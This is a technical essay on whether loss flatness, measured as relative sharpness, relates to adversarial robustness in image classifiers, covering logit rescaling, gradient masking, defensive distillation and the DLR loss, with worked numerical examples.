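Multiplying the logits by 5 makes relative sharpness about 90 times smaller. No prediction changes, and every adversarial example still works.

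As the scale grows, relative sharpness rises to a peak at a logit difference of about 2.4, then falls. Shrinking the logits to a tenth therefore makes the loss look flat, as enlarging them does. Walter and colleagues describe larger scales as flatter, but for relative sharpness this holds only above the peak.

They also present a lemma that if a sharpness measure grows at most polynomially with the sizes of the weights and the Hessian, logit rescaling drives it to zero. The lemma is false as stated, because the norm of the weights meets this condition but grows with $s$. The proof can be repaired for measures that also shrink at least as fast as some power of the Hessian, such as the Hessian's trace, its top eigenvalue and relative sharpness. If the network classifies every example correctly, the Hessian shrinks exponentially with $s$, which outweighs any polynomial growth in the weights.

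A weight perturbation large enough to change a correct prediction still raises the loss after the logits are rescaled. Suppose a perturbation of a certain relative size lowers the logit difference from 2 to $-0.2$, raising the loss by 0.67. After the logits are multiplied by 5, the same relative perturbation lowers the difference from 10 to $-1$ and raises the loss by 1.31. Measuring sharpness over a finite, layer-relative radius can therefore detect a fragility that the Hessian misses.

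### Following the loss along an attack

Walter and colleagues changed the flatness of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining it, by multiplying its last-layer weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. They generated adversarial attacks once, on the original network, using 25 PGD steps of Euclidean length 0.001, and then measured each rescaled network's loss along the same paths.

At large scales, the loss on most images hardly rose over the whole path. In one example, the loss rose steadily from the first step at a scale of 0.5, but at a scale of 50 it stayed almost constant and then jumped. Three other architectures and CIFAR-100 gave similar results.

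A two-class example shows why the loss jumps. Suppose the logit difference starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 with every attack step, so the prediction changes at step 20. If the logits are multiplied by 0.5, the loss rises gradually from 0.31 to 0.69 at step 20 and 0.83 at step 25. If they are multiplied by 50, the loss is still below 0.01 at step 19, then rises to 0.69 at step 20 and reaches 25 by step 25. The flat region ends at the decision boundary, which rescaling does not move.

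The attack was also very weak, lowering the original network's test accuracy only from about 93% to 90.33%. The smaller rise in loss at large scales therefore mostly concerns images that the attack could not make the network misclassify.

Comparing images within the original network gives better evidence for a link between flatness and robustness, because the images share a logit scale. Images with lower relative sharpness before the attack tended to have wider flat regions along their attack paths. The correlation was strong on CIFAR-10 and weaker on CIFAR-100.

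Walter and colleagues then measured relative sharpness during a stronger attack, ten steps of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Sharpness rose quickly to a peak near the decision boundary, where the network was least certain, then fell almost to zero as it became confident in a wrong class. They call this flat region of confident errors the "Uncanny Valley". Some attacks on the language models Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco also made the loss sharper and then flatter.

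A simple threshold on sharpness separated clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. However, an attacker who knew about the threshold could probably evade it by stopping the attack at a point where the sharpness is similar to that of a clean image.

### When a flat loss hides adversarial examples

A flat loss can also make a network seem robust. When the network is extremely confident, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is $-(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit difference. If that difference is 2 and we multiply the logits by 100, $1-p$ is about $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic, about $10^{-45}$.

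Walter and colleagues demonstrated this with the ten-step $\ell_\infty$ attack. Their ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0% at the original scale. When they multiplied the last layer's weights by 100, its robust accuracy appeared to be 93%, equal to its clean accuracy. Yet every adversarial example from the original network also fooled the rescaled networks.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, created the same problem through training. It trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$, then removes the division after training. The network compensates by learning logits roughly $T$ times larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports an average total logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary digit classifier and 482 in one trained with $T=100$. An existing attack that aimed for a chosen wrong digit succeeded only 0.45%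 of the time against the distilled network. That attack used gradients of the logits and was poorly suited to such large values. Carlini and Wagner used gradients of the output probabilities instead, and divided the logits by $T$ to stop those gradients from vanishing. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time, compared with 86% against an ordinary network.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines an adversarial training method that gives some training examples more weight than others. It finds that this weighting can mask gradients in a way that is hard to detect unless the attack rescales the logits.

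Dividing the logits by several constants and repeating PGD is therefore a useful check. A more systematic solution is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), the loss that Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack. Let $z_y$ be the correct class's logit and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ the three largest logits. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

If the logits are 4, 2 and 0 and the first class is correct, this gives $-0.5$. Multiplying all three logits by 100 still gives $-0.5$, so the rescaling does not make the gradient vanish.

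The DLR loss still depends on gradients, which are uninformative if a defence makes the network's output change abruptly between nearby inputs. For one such defence, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when run alone for longer.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists five warning signs that a defence is hiding gradients:

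- Single-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients work better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation do not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation radius does not make attacks more successful.

The network rescaled by 100 shows the second sign, because adversarial examples copied from the original network succeed where PGD fails. But a network can show none of the five signs and still not be robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. Attacks that account for the randomness when estimating gradients still break it.

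### From rescaled networks to trained ones

The rescaled networks have a flat clean loss, even when we measure flatness by relative sharpness, but they still have adversarial examples. A flat clean loss is therefore not sufficient for robustness. This conclusion depends only on the adversarial examples, so the false robustness certificate in Walter and colleagues' paper does not affect it.

Despite these tests, flatness may still be related to robustness among networks trained in the usual way. Ordinary training does not multiply the final logits by 50, and networks trained in similar ways may have similar logit scales. If so, differences in sharpness between them could reflect how close the training examples are to the decision boundary.

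In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained small networks to separate two concentric rings of points and moved the inner ring closer to the outer one. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but relative sharpness increased as the gap narrowed. They conclude that sharpness can indicate a tight decision boundary without memorization.

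The result also fits a link between flatness and robustness, although they did not attack these networks. If the rings have radii of 1 and 0.9, some points must lie within 0.05 of any boundary between them, so no network can be robust to larger perturbations at every point. The narrow gap between the rings could cause both the high sharpness and the low robustness.

### Robust networks with a sharp loss

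The opposite case, a robust network with a sharp loss, is easy to construct if we measure sharpness by the plain Hessian. We can express colour values on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and divide the first layer's weights by 255. The network computes the same function of each image, but the Hessian with respect to those weights becomes 65,025 times larger. Opazo criticized the norm-times-trace proxy for a similar weakness, its dependence on a shared vector in the class rows.

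Exact relative sharpness is harder to fool in this direction. For two classes and a linear last layer, let $c$ be the distance from a correctly classified example's features to the decision boundary, divided by the length of the feature vector. If the logit difference is $u$, the example's relative sharpness is

$$\kappa=\frac{u^2p(1-p)}{c^2}\le\frac{0.44}{c^2},$$

because $u^2p(1-p)$ is largest at $u\approx2.4$. Rearranging gives $c\le0.66/\sqrt\kappa$. An example with a relative sharpness of 100 must therefore have features within 6.6% of their length from the boundary. High relative sharpness thus guarantees fragility in feature space, whereas low relative sharpness does not guarantee robustness.

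A network can be sharp in weight space but robust to input changes if the attacker cannot change most of its feature vector. Suppose the input is a single number, $1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The last layer receives this number and a constant feature of 100. It puts zero weight on the constant, so the logit difference is 2.4 times the input. An attacker has to move the input all the way to zero to reach the boundary, with or without the constant, because input changes do not affect it. Adding the constant raises relative sharpness from 0.44 to about 4,400, because changing its weight by only 0.024, or 1% of the weight norm, is enough to bring one of the classes to the boundary.

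Adversarial training is a less artificial case. Walter and colleagues repeated their loss measurements on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and found that the flat regions around images were about 20 times wider than in the ordinary network. The figure is approximate, since it matches the ratio between the attack radii they used for the two networks. Yet the trace of the Hessian was slightly higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. They attribute the higher trace to the network's lower confidence, which raises curvature even when the decision boundary is farther away.

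Mason-Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern for common corruptions such as noise and compression. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under several conditions, using the same ten sets of initial weights for each. The table shows averages over the ten runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 58.6% | 35 |
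| With SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 75 |
| With weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 60 |
| With weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 67.1% | 89 |
| With data augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 2,903 |
| With data augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 4,971 |

The network with the lowest relative sharpness was among the least accurate on corrupted images, and the one with the highest was the most accurate. Even SAM, which is designed to find flat minima, increased relative sharpness in every comparison.

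Confidence could again explain much of this. The published accuracies and generalization gaps imply that the baseline classified about 100% of its training images correctly, compared with 97.7% for the network trained with augmentation and SAM. A network that fits its training images perfectly and confidently has a nearly flat loss on them.

The higher accuracy on corrupted images also comes largely from higher accuracy overall. Corruption lowered accuracy by 13.4 percentage points for the baseline and 19.4 for the sharpest network. The two networks trained with SAM but without augmentation lost about 13 points each, so their gains on corrupted images were almost the same as their gains on clean ones.
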